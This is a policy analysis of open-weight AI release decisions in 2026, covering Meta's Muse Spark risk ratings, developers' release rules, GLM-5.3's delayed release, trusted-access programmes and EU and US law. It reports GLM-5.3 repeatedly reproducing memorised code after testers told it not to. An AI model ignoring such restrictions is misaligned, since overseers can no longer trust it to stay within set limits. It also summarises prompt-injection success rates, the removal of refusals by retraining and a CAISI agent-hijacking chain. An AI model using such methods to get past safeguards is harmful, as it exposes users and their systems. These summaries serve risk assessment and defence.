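Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, rated Spark "high risk" in chemistry and biology because the company's testers couldn't rule out that, without safeguards, it would materially help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack. The report rated Spark "moderate or lower" for hacking and for loss of control, where people can no longer direct an AI system or shut it down.

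Meta then added refusals, software to detect people who persistently misuse the model, and long-term monitoring for possible attackers. With these safeguards, it judged the chemical and biological risk to be moderate or lower too. The refusals looked strong, as the finished assistant scored 98% on BioTIER, a test of dangerous biology requests, compared with 75% for GPT-5.4. But the refusals are the only one of these safeguards that a download would include, and users can remove them.

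In May, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, called Spark unsuitable for open release. That was consistent with the rating, but the April report also gives a reason to doubt that opening Spark would have changed much. Meta had tested how well Spark and three unnamed open models got past the obstacles that normally stop an attacker. The best of the three scored higher than Spark on biological threats (56 against 50), the same on carrying out an operation (92) and lower on chemical threats (53 against 67).

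Spark 1.1, also closed, followed on 9 July. Meta (2026) again rated the model high risk before safeguards. In its summary, Meta rates loss of control as moderate risk or lower but reports high risk in several domains, which suggests that it now rated hacking as high risk, along with chemistry and biology.

In early August, Meta launched Spark 1.2 as a closed model. Five days later, Patience recounts, it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, and promised to publish those of Spark 1.2 as well.

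According to Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of Meta's model card, Meta's safety framework covers only "Frontier AI", and Glimmer doesn't qualify because it is generally less capable than Spark. Meta assessed Glimmer anyway, as a precaution, and rated its risk moderate or lower in chemistry and biology, hacking, and loss of control. It ran tests only for chemistry and biology. For the other two, it reasoned that the first Spark's risk had been moderate or lower and that Glimmer is weaker.

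That inference is weak for hacking. The first Spark got its rating mostly because it did poorly on hacking tests. It solved 65% of the puzzles in a standard test at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Claude Opus 4.6, and completed none of ten longer scenarios. Meta also cited Spark's refusals and described its monitoring for misuse as an additional control, but neither can be relied on once people have downloaded Glimmer. And because Meta built Glimmer for coding and for long tasks with tools, its hacking skill could be closer to Spark's than its general ability is. Results from the same hacking tests on Glimmer would have been a better basis for its rating.

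Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights, on 15 October. Arab48, an Arabic-language news site citing SiliconANGLE, describes it as Spark 1.2 with extra safety training for use outside Meta's own controls. Meta said the model had met the release thresholds in its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that the stronger Muse Wonder will stay proprietary.

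### Whether Meta counts safeguards that a user can remove

The answer matters for Spark Open because Meta had found earlier versions safe enough to release only with safeguards. Meta published the rules it applied to the first Spark in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. On launch day, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) described them as a more rigorous version of Meta's original framework. Meta released Spark Open under a differently named successor to the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, so the April wording may not have governed that decision.

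Under the April rules, Meta rates a frontier model's risk before adding safeguards. A model is high risk if releasing it could substantially contribute to one of the attacks Meta has described in advance. It is critical risk if merely continuing to develop it could do so, or if its release would uniquely enable an attack and no safeguard could prevent this. Meta may release a high-risk model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower and testers have confirmed that the safeguards work.

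For hacking, Meta starts with simple challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category, its risk rating stays at moderate or lower. A model can reach 75% even if only 13% of its attempts succeed, because ten independent attempts give it a 1 − 0.87¹⁰ = 75% chance of solving a challenge at least once. Allowing repeated attempts is a sensible way to test an open-weight model, because someone who has downloaded it can keep trying offline.

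A model that reaches 75% counts as high risk until Meta has run harder tests. It remains high risk if, for example, it completes an attack on a realistic company network without setting off any alerts, or produces a working exploit for a critical flaw in popular software.

Meta also says which attackers its safeguards have to withstand. For a closed model, it considers people who can send requests and try jailbreaks, and for an open-weight model it also considers people who can change the model's behaviour through further training. Meta would also train an open-weight model in the dangerous subject to estimate the most capability anyone could get from it.

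Under a strict reading of these rules, a removable safeguard counts only to the extent that it survives retraining. Wallace and colleagues' test of gpt-oss showed that refusals barely survive it. So a model that is high risk before safeguards should normally stay closed.

The framework's numerical example is less strict. For a model above moderate risk, Meta would accept refusals or safe answers to 80% of BioTIER's requests, and to 40% under each attack in a typical set. A copy that someone has retrained to comply would score close to zero, so an open-weight model could pass only if Meta left retraining out of the set. Meta promises that its report on each model will list and justify the attacks it used, so outsiders should be able to see which version of the rule it applied.

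Meta also chose an unusual baseline, considering whether a model makes an attack cheaper or faster than it would be without frontier AI. The baseline therefore doesn't rise with each release, and Meta can't use a rival's open model to justify releasing a dangerous one. But Meta departed from this baseline when it judged Glimmer "unlikely to materially enable new threats" because larger open-weight models were already more capable.

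### What changed between May and October

One thing that changed was the competition. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July. Meta later gave K3 the same chemistry and biology tests that it had given Spark in April:

| Test (% correct) | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Kimi K3 | First Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 41.5 | 50.6 | 58.9 | 54.4 |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 52.3 | 54.0 | 59.6 | 55.7 |
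| Virology (VCT) | 37.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 49.7 |
| Weapons-related biology (WMDP) | 86.5 | 85.9 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| Weapons-related chemistry (WMDP) | 75.2 | 80.5 | 84.2 | 85.6 |
| Laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 80.2 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 87.3 |

K3 did better on three tests and Spark on the other three, and their averages are almost identical (70.3 and 70.2). By the time Meta opened Spark 1.2, anyone could already download a model about as knowledgeable in these subjects as the one Meta had held back in April. This is the best safety argument for the reversal, but it doesn't fully apply to Spark Open, which is two versions newer than the Spark in the table and may be more capable.

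In its announcement, Meta instead cited the extra safety training, said the results showed "strong safeguards", and reported that the model had met its thresholds. Such training makes accidental harm less likely and misuse by a casual user somewhat harder, but it can't explain why a model became safe to give to someone willing to retrain it.

Meta rated the first Spark high risk because it couldn't rule out serious help to an attacker, not because it found that Spark would provide such help. More realistic tests could therefore lower such a rating without any change in the model. The relevant evidence is how Spark Open performs after someone has removed its refusals and trained it for harm. In the announcement, Meta gives its verdict, refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report.

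By October, Muse Wonder had also overtaken Spark as Meta's best model, so Meta gave up less by publishing Spark. Meta's directors had by then taken on a role in approving releases. This gives Meta another check, since under the April rules either the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk could approve a model.

The order of events is a reason for some suspicion. Meta promised the weights in August but only announced in October that the model had passed, and a company that has publicly promised a release will find it embarrassing to fail the model. But Meta had at first kept a high-risk model closed, and it continued to hold back its strongest one.

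Meta's record partly supports the last premise of the case for a split. The company had tests that could distinguish Glimmer from Spark, at least in biology, and had written down its thresholds before most of these decisions. But it exempted one model because that model was weaker than another, and it changed its mind about Spark without explaining in the announcement which finding had changed.

### What other developers do

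Few developers have explained their choices as fully as Meta, so for most of them the rule has to come from what they publish:

| Developer | Open model | Closed model | Stated or apparent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Muse Wonder (2026) | Stated: open a model that meets the framework's thresholds |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss (August 2025) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Stated: gpt-oss stayed below the High threshold even when retrained for harm |
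| Google | Gemma 4 (by August 2026) | Gemini | Apparent: open a line of smaller models |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | Mistral Medium 3 (May 2025) | Apparent: decide product by product |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8, small and large (2026) | Qwen3-Max (September 2025) | Apparent: open most models, with stricter terms for the largest |
| DeepSeek | R1 (January 2025), V4-Pro (2026) | No closed flagship | Apparent: open everything |
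| xAI | Grok 2.5 (August 2025) | Grok 4 (July 2025) | Stated: open older models once newer ones replace them |
| Anthropic | None | All Claude models | Apparent: keep everything closed |

Mistral published the weights of its large model but kept a medium one closed. Safety can hardly have been the reason, but a company that wants to sell access to a mid-priced product might well make this choice.

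Google and OpenAI both open models that are weaker than their best, but their approaches would differ if a small model turned out to be dangerous. OpenAI gave as a reason for publishing gpt-oss that the retrained copy stayed below the threshold, so crossing it would have counted against release. A rule of simply opening the smaller line of models doesn't obviously account for a bad result, although a developer that follows it may still run safety tests and act on them.

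DeepSeek and Anthropic have the simplest policies because neither sorts its models into open and closed ones. DeepSeek releases its models openly, which would be a problem if one became dangerous enough to keep closed. Anthropic keeps all of its models closed, including the old and small ones that a split policy would open.

### Four rules that give different answers

Apart from keeping everything closed, developers mostly use some version of four rules. They open what is small, what trails their own best model, what stays below a threshold of dangerous ability, or everything. For a model like Gemma the four agree, which makes them look more alike than they are. They come apart on these models:

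| Model | Open if small | Open if behind the developer's best | Open if below a danger threshold | Open everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open | No | Yes | Yes, according to Meta | Yes |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion weights | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A laptop model trained for hacking (hypothetical) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 | No | No | Probably not | Yes |

A size rule would have kept Spark Open closed whatever its test results. That would be a mistake if the model is below Meta's thresholds, because businesses and universities that can afford to run it would lose a useful tool with no gain in safety. The rule's advantage is that nobody can dispute the result, since anyone can count the weights in a file. The result of a danger test depends on who ran it and how hard they tried.

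A rule that developers may open only models weaker than their own best would be too strict for some developers and too permissive for leading ones. It would have kept the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 closed because it was the strongest model in Ai2's line when the institute released it, even though far more capable models were already public. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026 and had a stronger successor, Mythos 5, by June. The rule would then have allowed Anthropic to publish Mythos Preview's weights, even though the model's hacking ability had worried Britain's AI Security Institute.

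Meta used a form of this rule when it exempted Glimmer from its framework for being weaker than Spark. The exemption did little harm at Glimmer's level of ability. But under the same definition, Spark Open could also count as exempt if Meta compared it with Muse Wonder. Meta evidently didn't exempt Spark Open, since it tested the model against its framework.

Only the threshold rule catches the hypothetical hacking model. Meta's inference about Glimmer's hacking ability would not hold for such a model.

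GLM-5.3 is the clearest case against opening every model. Under Meta's April standard, building a working exploit for a critical flaw in widely used software is enough for a high rating, and Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 built one for a browser with little human help. Supporters of opening every model can respond that defenders get the model too, which is somewhat persuasive for software that updates itself.

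The threshold rule seems the best of the four because it is the only one based on the danger itself, but it is also the hardest to apply. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, for example, it completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts. Meta's standard is also one success in ten, but it requires the model to avoid setting off alerts, which the institutes' test didn't penalise. Whether K3 is high risk could therefore depend on how the test treats alerts.

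A developer could save effort by combining the rules, using a model's size to decide how closely to examine it but not whether to release it. The developer might publish very small, general-purpose models after a few quick tests, and reserve the expensive retraining tests for models that are large, specialised or close to the best open ones.

### The November 2026 framework

In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November, Concordia AI and Z.ai try to write a threshold rule specifically for open weights. Tse and colleagues take a developer through six stages: identifying the risks, setting thresholds, analysing the model, deciding whether the risk is acceptable, reducing it, and organising oversight. Meta couldn't have followed the framework because it released both Glimmer and Spark Open before publication, but running the two models through the stages shows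 what the framework would have required.

The framework covers open-weight models whose abilities in a dangerous field approach the current frontier. Glimmer probably falls outside it because it scored below K3 on all six chemistry and biology tests, though its hacking ability is uncertain. Spark Open is more likely to be covered, since even the first Spark came close to leading models in biology.

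Tse and colleagues then have the developer list ways people could misuse the model and ways it could cause accidents. Misuse in chemistry and biology belongs at the top of Spark Open's list because of the model's earlier ratings, and hacking should be on it too. For Glimmer, accidents deserve as much attention as misuse, because Meta designed it to act on a person's own computer, where it may read private files and use other programs. In one test, attacks that hid instructions in material the model reads succeeded 28% of the time against Glimmer, compared with 26% for Gemma 4 and 40% for a Qwen model of similar size.

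Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it more likely. Meta's April framework covers it, but Meta thinks the risk may be similar for open and closed models.

A developer weighs where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do without safeguards, and how well society could withstand the harm. Opening the model is too risky when the first three together could do more harm than society can absorb. No formula settles this, and two careful developers could reach different answers.

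An open-weight model should face a lower limit on dangerous ability than a closed one, because its developer can't screen users or cut them off. Spark 1.2 was acceptable as a service on Meta's computers, but that doesn't show its weights were acceptable to publish. Changing how people get the model is a reason to test again. Tse and colleagues also call for new tests after a material change in post-training, and Spark Open involved both changes.

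In its analysis, the developer tries to find the worst that someone could do with the weights. It fine-tunes the model for harm, edits the model's internal calculations and gives outside auditors full access. It then compares the results with what people can already do with existing tools and models.

Meta tested Glimmer alongside Gemma, Qwen and K3 and found it roughly in line with others of its size. But the model card describes no test in which Meta retrained Glimmer for harm. This omission matters less for biology than for hacking, because an attacker interested in biology would have little reason to start with Glimmer when larger and more knowledgeable open models already exist.

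K3 is the natural comparison for Spark Open. According to Meta's benchmark results, as reported by Arab48, Spark Open scored 76.4 on a coding test, compared with 85 for K3, but beat K3 on a test of choosing and using tools. General tests like these can't show whether Spark Open adds to the danger. A proper comparison would require retraining both models for harm with the same effort, then testing their biology and hacking abilities.

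**Decision.** The developer places the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | What it means | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even for copies that others modify | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further measures | Release in stages, or only to selected users |
| Red | The model crosses a line for unacceptable harm | Suspend or postpone release |

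Glimmer looks green for chemistry and biology, and Meta could have used its existing tests to confirm the same for hacking. Spark Open is harder to place. A model is green only if the risk from an "uncensored" copy is acceptable, and Meta had rated Spark 1.1 high risk without safeguards three months earlier. Unless newer tests overturned that rating for Spark 1.2, Spark Open belongs in yellow at best.

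Meta did treat it that way in one respect. It offered Spark 1.2 through its own service for about ten weeks before publishing the weights, and Tse and colleagues count hosting a model while the developer evaluates it as a form of staged release. But for the model to move from yellow to green, Meta would still need to have found something during those weeks that made the risk of a modified copy acceptable.

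Tse and colleagues rank filtering the training data among the most durable safeguards. The safety training that Meta lists for Glimmer, and extended for Spark Open, is much easier to undo. A developer that decides to release a model openly after training it usually can't filter the data without starting again. To filter Spark's data, Meta would have had to plan the open release before training the model.

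After release, Meta can't monitor downloaded copies of Spark, but it can look for indirect signs of misuse. People who misuse Spark on Meta's own service may reveal methods that others are using on the open version, and Meta can search sites such as Hugging Face for copies that have had their refusals removed. Tse and colleagues also mention hidden marks in a model's output or weights that help trace their origin, but people can remove these marks.

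The companies that host Spark Open, which at launch included Fireworks AI, Groq and Together AI, can see much more. They could check their customers' identities and watch for suspicious use. Meta has some influence over the largest hosts, because its licence requires them to sign a separate agreement. Meta could make monitoring a condition of that agreement, which would give a commercial clause some value for safety. The condition would not cover someone running the model on two Mac Studios.

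The last stage is oversight, inside the developer and among the companies that adapt or host the model. Outside auditors should have full access before release, and the developer should publish enough documentation for others to check its claims. Spark Open's promised evaluation report would be part of that documentation, but outsiders who wanted to object to the release needed it before 15 October.

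The framework shares a weakness with Meta's because both let the developer judge its own model. Tse and colleagues recommend outside audits mainly for open models that exceed the closed frontier, which neither of Meta's models did. Z.ai, which helped write the framework, publishes its strongest models, and the framework presents the company's handling of GLM-5.3 as an example of careful release. An outside body applying the same steps might have put GLM-5.3 in a stricter zone.

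The framework also does not settle who is responsible for harm from a modified copy. If one person removes Spark Open's refusals, another site hosts the modified model and someone else uses it in an attack, Meta may have followed every step of the framework and still be unable to withdraw the model.

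## Opening later or to some: delay and trusted access

A developer with a dangerous model can wait to publish the weights until defenders are ready, or it can keep the weights private and let vetted people use the model. Z.ai tried some of both with GLM-5.3 in August 2026.

### The adaptation buffer

The case for delay starts from how quickly a given ability gets cheaper. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), points out that training the best model costs more each year, while reproducing any fixed level of ability costs less. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Misuse depends on fixed abilities, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, so a policy that covers only the largest training runs will eventually fail to cover models with those abilities.

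Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, was responding to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now runs AI at Meta. The three wanted to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, securing model weights and building in safeguards. Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that even real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation, and that they were enforceable only because enriched uranium is hard to obtain.

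Toner agrees that misuse could be catastrophic. She proposes treating the time between an ability appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available as an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had similarly proposed reducing the harm expected from a given spread of an ability rather than limiting the spread.

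Much of the preparation doesn't involve AI. For cybersecurity, Toner suggests teaching the operators of critical infrastructure what attacks to expect, building the best models' capabilities into widely used security software, and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks sooner, and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She offers both lists as a sketch because she isn't an expert in either field.

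The time defenders have is roughly:

usable buffer = date the ability becomes widely available − date defenders can clearly see it coming

Keeping a model closed delays the date its capabilities become openly available, and better testing and forecasting let defenders know earlier that they are coming. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that its models' score on hacking puzzles had risen from 27% to 76% in three months and warned that coming models might reach its High level, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and GLM-5.3, which is nearly as good at building exploits, became downloadable at the end of August. Defenders who acted on the December warning had about eight months to prepare for GLM-5.3's release, compared with between four and five for those who waited for Mythos Preview.

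In June, the leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations.

### How the buffer compares with a patch and a vaccine

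Estimates of the lag on cyber skills run from about four months, the American government's figure for GLM-5.3, to the six or seven that Barry found. Software makers work to similar deadlines. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives a maker 90 days to repair a flaw. If the maker meets that deadline, the team waits another 30 days for users to install the repair before it publishes the details. If a repair takes those full 120 days, the comparison looks like this:

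| Defence | Time needed | Done within 4 months? | Done within 7 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | Days, once a repair exists | Usually | Usually |
| Software repaired and installed in 120 days | About 4 months | Only for flaws found at the very start | For flaws found in the first 3 months |
| Equipment that nobody updates | No limit | No | No |
| COVID-19 vaccine, from genetic sequence to first authorisation | About 11 months | No | No |
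| Vaccinating most people | Longer still | No | No |

For ordinary software, a few more months of delay make a large difference. If defenders find flaws at a steady rate, they finish repairing almost none of them during a four-month delay, 43% during a seven-month delay and 67% during a one-year delay. Delay does little for equipment that nobody updates. As Anthropic noted in June 2026, much real-world harm comes from flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices. The owners of unpatched devices would have to replace or disconnect them.

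Neither buffer is long enough for a vaccine, so in biology delay mainly helps defences that work against any virus. For some dangers the buffer may already be over. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 on cyber and biology tasks. GPT-5.5 came out more than a year after OpenAI's warning, so people can probably already download a model with the ability OpenAI warned about. Scores on such tasks don't show that a novice would succeed in a laboratory, but holding back a new model no longer gives defenders more time to prepare for that danger. It could still give them time to prepare for a stronger one,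 such as help with designing a new virus.

Toner also warns that a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. GLM-5.3 is close to an example, because Z.ai made it from GLM-5.2 through post-training alone. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so another well-equipped laboratory could have attempted similar training.

### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

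On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and began offering it through its own products and programming interface, but held back the weights. Z.ai said it needed about two weeks to finish security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. Baptista and Chen describe three of the safeguards: software that screens risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks while still helping with bug fixes, teaching and authorised security tests. Z.ai would open the most sensitive cyber functions only to verified users, beginning with selected partners.

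Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. GLM-5.2 had come with the permissive MIT licence, but GLM-5.3 has its own. According to the Chinese technology site IT Home, the new licence allows fine-tuning and commercial use, and requires a security review only from organisations with a yearly turnover above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service. The requirement covers the largest cloud companies, but not small hosts or criminal groups running their own copies.

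Vetted security partners took part in the assessment, but outsiders can't tell what they tried or found. Z.ai's model card gives scores for coding and hacking but no results from the safety assessment. The hacking scores match those Z.ai announced on 14 August, so there is no sign that the model became less capable of attacks in those two weeks. Once the weights were public, Z.ai could enforce its limit on sensitive functions only on its own service, and Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would then have no control over how people modified or used the model.

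Later tests suggest that the added safeguards made little difference to tasks that look like security work. Irregular tested the official version of GLM-5.3 in October and got no refusals, and SaferAI had got none from GLM-5.2. The tests differed, so this is a rough comparison. Help Net Security reports that GLM-5.3 also repeatedly reproduced code from memory to reach correct answers after Irregular had told it not to. Irregular advised organisations to test whether the model follows restrictions before giving it more freedom. Z.ai can correct this fault in its next model, but not in the copies people already have. Hugging Face has counted about 410,000 downloads in a single month.

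The delay was also short compared with the time repairs take. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that by 14 August Z.ai had publicly disclosed only 53 of the 2,436 flaws on its list and was still notifying projects about others. Some of the undisclosed flaws may already have had repairs. But a maintainer Z.ai notified that day had two weeks before anyone could download the model and use it to look for the same flaw, compared with the 90 days Project Zero allows.

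Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying its weights before. He took the delay as a sign that Chinese practice was maturing. Concordia AI later co-wrote its risk framework with Z.ai, so it isn't a fully independent judge. After Irregular's findings, Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Reuters in a report carried by The Straits Times that China's AI industry needed stronger checks and more safety testing, though he expected the leading laboratories to make corrections.

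Western reactions were also divided. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasted Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models, but welcomed the release. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic judged that Z.ai's lax safeguards had significantly increased what malicious actors can do, but acknowledged that defenders could also benefit.

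Wagner's point about precedent and Anthropic's complaint are compatible. Z.ai publicly accepted that a model's abilities can be a reason to delay its release, which makes it harder for the company to release a more dangerous model immediately. But two weeks is far too short to serve as an adaptation buffer.

### Opening models once they are old

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ties openness to age. It published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, a month after launching Grok 4. Musk said at the time that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, which would have been around February 2026. It isn't clear whether xAI kept to that date.

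Opening an old model costs a developer little, because few customers pay for a model that has two successors. It also tends to add little risk, because open models of similar ability usually exist by then. If the company has promised a release date, outsiders can easily check whether it released the model on time.

But the passing of time doesn't show that defenders are ready. A strong hacking model could reach its release date while most of the flaws it can find remain unrepaired, and a harmless model could needlessly stay closed for a year. A developer could instead tie release to a condition, for example that maintainers have had 120 days to deal with the flaws its model found. A company that earns money from a closed model can always claim, though, that defences aren't good enough yet. It would be more credible if it set a date in advance and had to publish its evidence whenever it postponed.

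### Who gets trusted access

Under trusted access, the developer keeps the weights and decides who may use the model's most dangerous abilities. Anthropic does this through Project Glasswing, which gives vetted organisations access to Mythos. Baptista and Chen describe the members as a consortium of Western companies. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in June that Anthropic would keep admitting more groups. OpenAI was preparing a programme for "qualifying users" in December 2025 and now runs one called Daybreak.

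A longer list of members helps more defenders but gives attackers more ways in. Suppose each member has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that an employee or a thief misuses its access. With 50 members, the chance of at least one case in a year is about 5%. With 5,000 members, it is over 99%. A developer can still tolerate far more of these cases than leaks of the weights, because it can see what an account did and close the account.

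The main objection is that such programmes leave out small defenders. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too, and that a few closed providers shouldn't control those tools. A volunteer who maintains code used by thousands of companies may have no employer to vouch for them, or may live in a country that the model's developer doesn't serve. Applying also takes time, which an organisation under attack doesn't have. Closed models refused to help Hugging Face in July, even though it is a well-known company.

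A developer can help some of these people without giving them the model. Vetting is easy for a scanning service like Z.ai's, since a maintainer only has to prove control of the project. OpenAI's similar tool, Aardvark, looks for flaws in code and proposes repairs. It was in private testing in December 2025. Scans of public code don't protect a small hospital's internal network, though, so the hospital would need to be admitted to an access programme or use a security company that already has been.

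### What a hosted model can't replace

A developer can offer most of the benefits of fine-tuning through a hosted service and can reject training examples meant to remove the model's safeguards. However, customers can't take the fine-tuned model elsewhere.

Some research also works well through trusted access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. When its testers combined them with a method for hijacking the agent, they could take over the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. CAISI found it without published weights, but AISI says that some safety research, including part of its own, requires them. A developer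 could let researchers do that work on its machines, but other scientists would need the developer's permission to repeat the experiment.

Privacy is harder to provide, and trusted access makes the problem worse. A developer that gives people access to a hacking model has to monitor how they use it, or it won't notice when one of them turns out to be an attacker. A security team that uses the model to examine its own network therefore reveals its weaknesses to another company. Encryption that hid the team's work from the developer would also prevent the monitoring that trusted access depends on.

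A hosted service also can't guarantee permanence. AISI lists one benefit of open weights as the provider's inability to change or withdraw the model. A closed developer could promise by contract to keep a version running for ten years, but the American government's order against Fable 5 took effect regardless of what customers had been promised.

Users who can wait may get a private, permanent copy if the developer later publishes the weights, as it might with a hacking model. If a model can help someone make a pandemic virus, people who need a private or permanent copy may have to settle for a version without that knowledge.

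## Where governments draw the line between exempt and regulated models

Developers have mostly decided for themselves which weights to publish. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that put extra duties on developers of the largest models, mainly to assess, document and report. None of these laws sets a level of dangerous ability above which a developer must keep its weights closed.

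### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Each company must document its model for regulators, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act exempts models released under a free and open-source licence from its first two duties. The exemption is modest because providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

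A model loses even this relief if it has "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. Its developer must also reduce those risks, report serious incidents, secure the model against theft and evaluate it, including through simulated attacks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can contest this, and the European Commission can add a model below that threshold because of its abilities or number of users.

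Developers can estimate the total for a language model with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × weights active for each token × training tokens

Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The model uses all 405 billion of its weights for each token, so training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the limit. Moonshot's much newer Kimi K2.5 took only 5.8 × 10²⁴ by Epoch AI's estimate, partly because it uses a small share of its weights for each token. Outsiders can't do the same calculation for Kimi K3 because Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much training data it used.

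To count as "open" under the Act, a model's developer must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The Act is looser than the Open Source Initiative's definition on training data, which the developer doesn't have to publish. It is stricter than "open-weight" on the licence, which must let anyone use, change and share the model. Under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, a licence fails if some commercial users need a separate one. Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open therefore probably don't count as open, since large hosts need an agreement with the developer. GLM-5.2 passes that test because it has a permissive MIT licence, regardless of whether it is more or less dangerous than the other two.

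Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties for the modification if the change uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For Kimi K2.5 that would be about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so a person who publishes an "uncensored" copy would normally take on no duties under this test.

A US bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would require anyone who significantly changes or retrains a model to publish their own disclosures, but it would exempt fully open-source models, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094*. The bill went to a House committee in March 2026.

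The AI Act lets the Commission fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order them to withdraw or recall a model. Recalling an open model can only end its official distribution. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which helps developers comply with the Act, partly accounts for this limit. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor open-weight models after release, and instead emphasizes safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model.

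### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes the developer's own fine-tuning. Anyone who releases such a model must publish a report on it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

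New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million, in an attempt to include distilled models that a compute threshold alone would miss.

| Law | Training compute | Developer's revenue | Relief for open weights |
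|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ for systemic risk | No threshold | Yes, but not for systemic-risk models |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ | Above $500 million for the heavier duties | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ | Above $500 million for the heavier duties | None |

SB 53 counts a model as deployed once its developer makes it available for others to use, modify or copy, so publishing weights triggers the same report as launching a chatbot. Its rules on securing weights apply only to unreleased weights, so publishing them doesn't break the rules. These two laws reach few open models. Llama 3.1 and Kimi K2.5, for example, both fall well below the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations.

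Congress may override parts of both laws. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would also bind developers that build the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in revenue. They would have to publish a safety plan, disclose the risks they assessed before each release, and hire licensed auditors every six months. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

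### Federal policy in the United States

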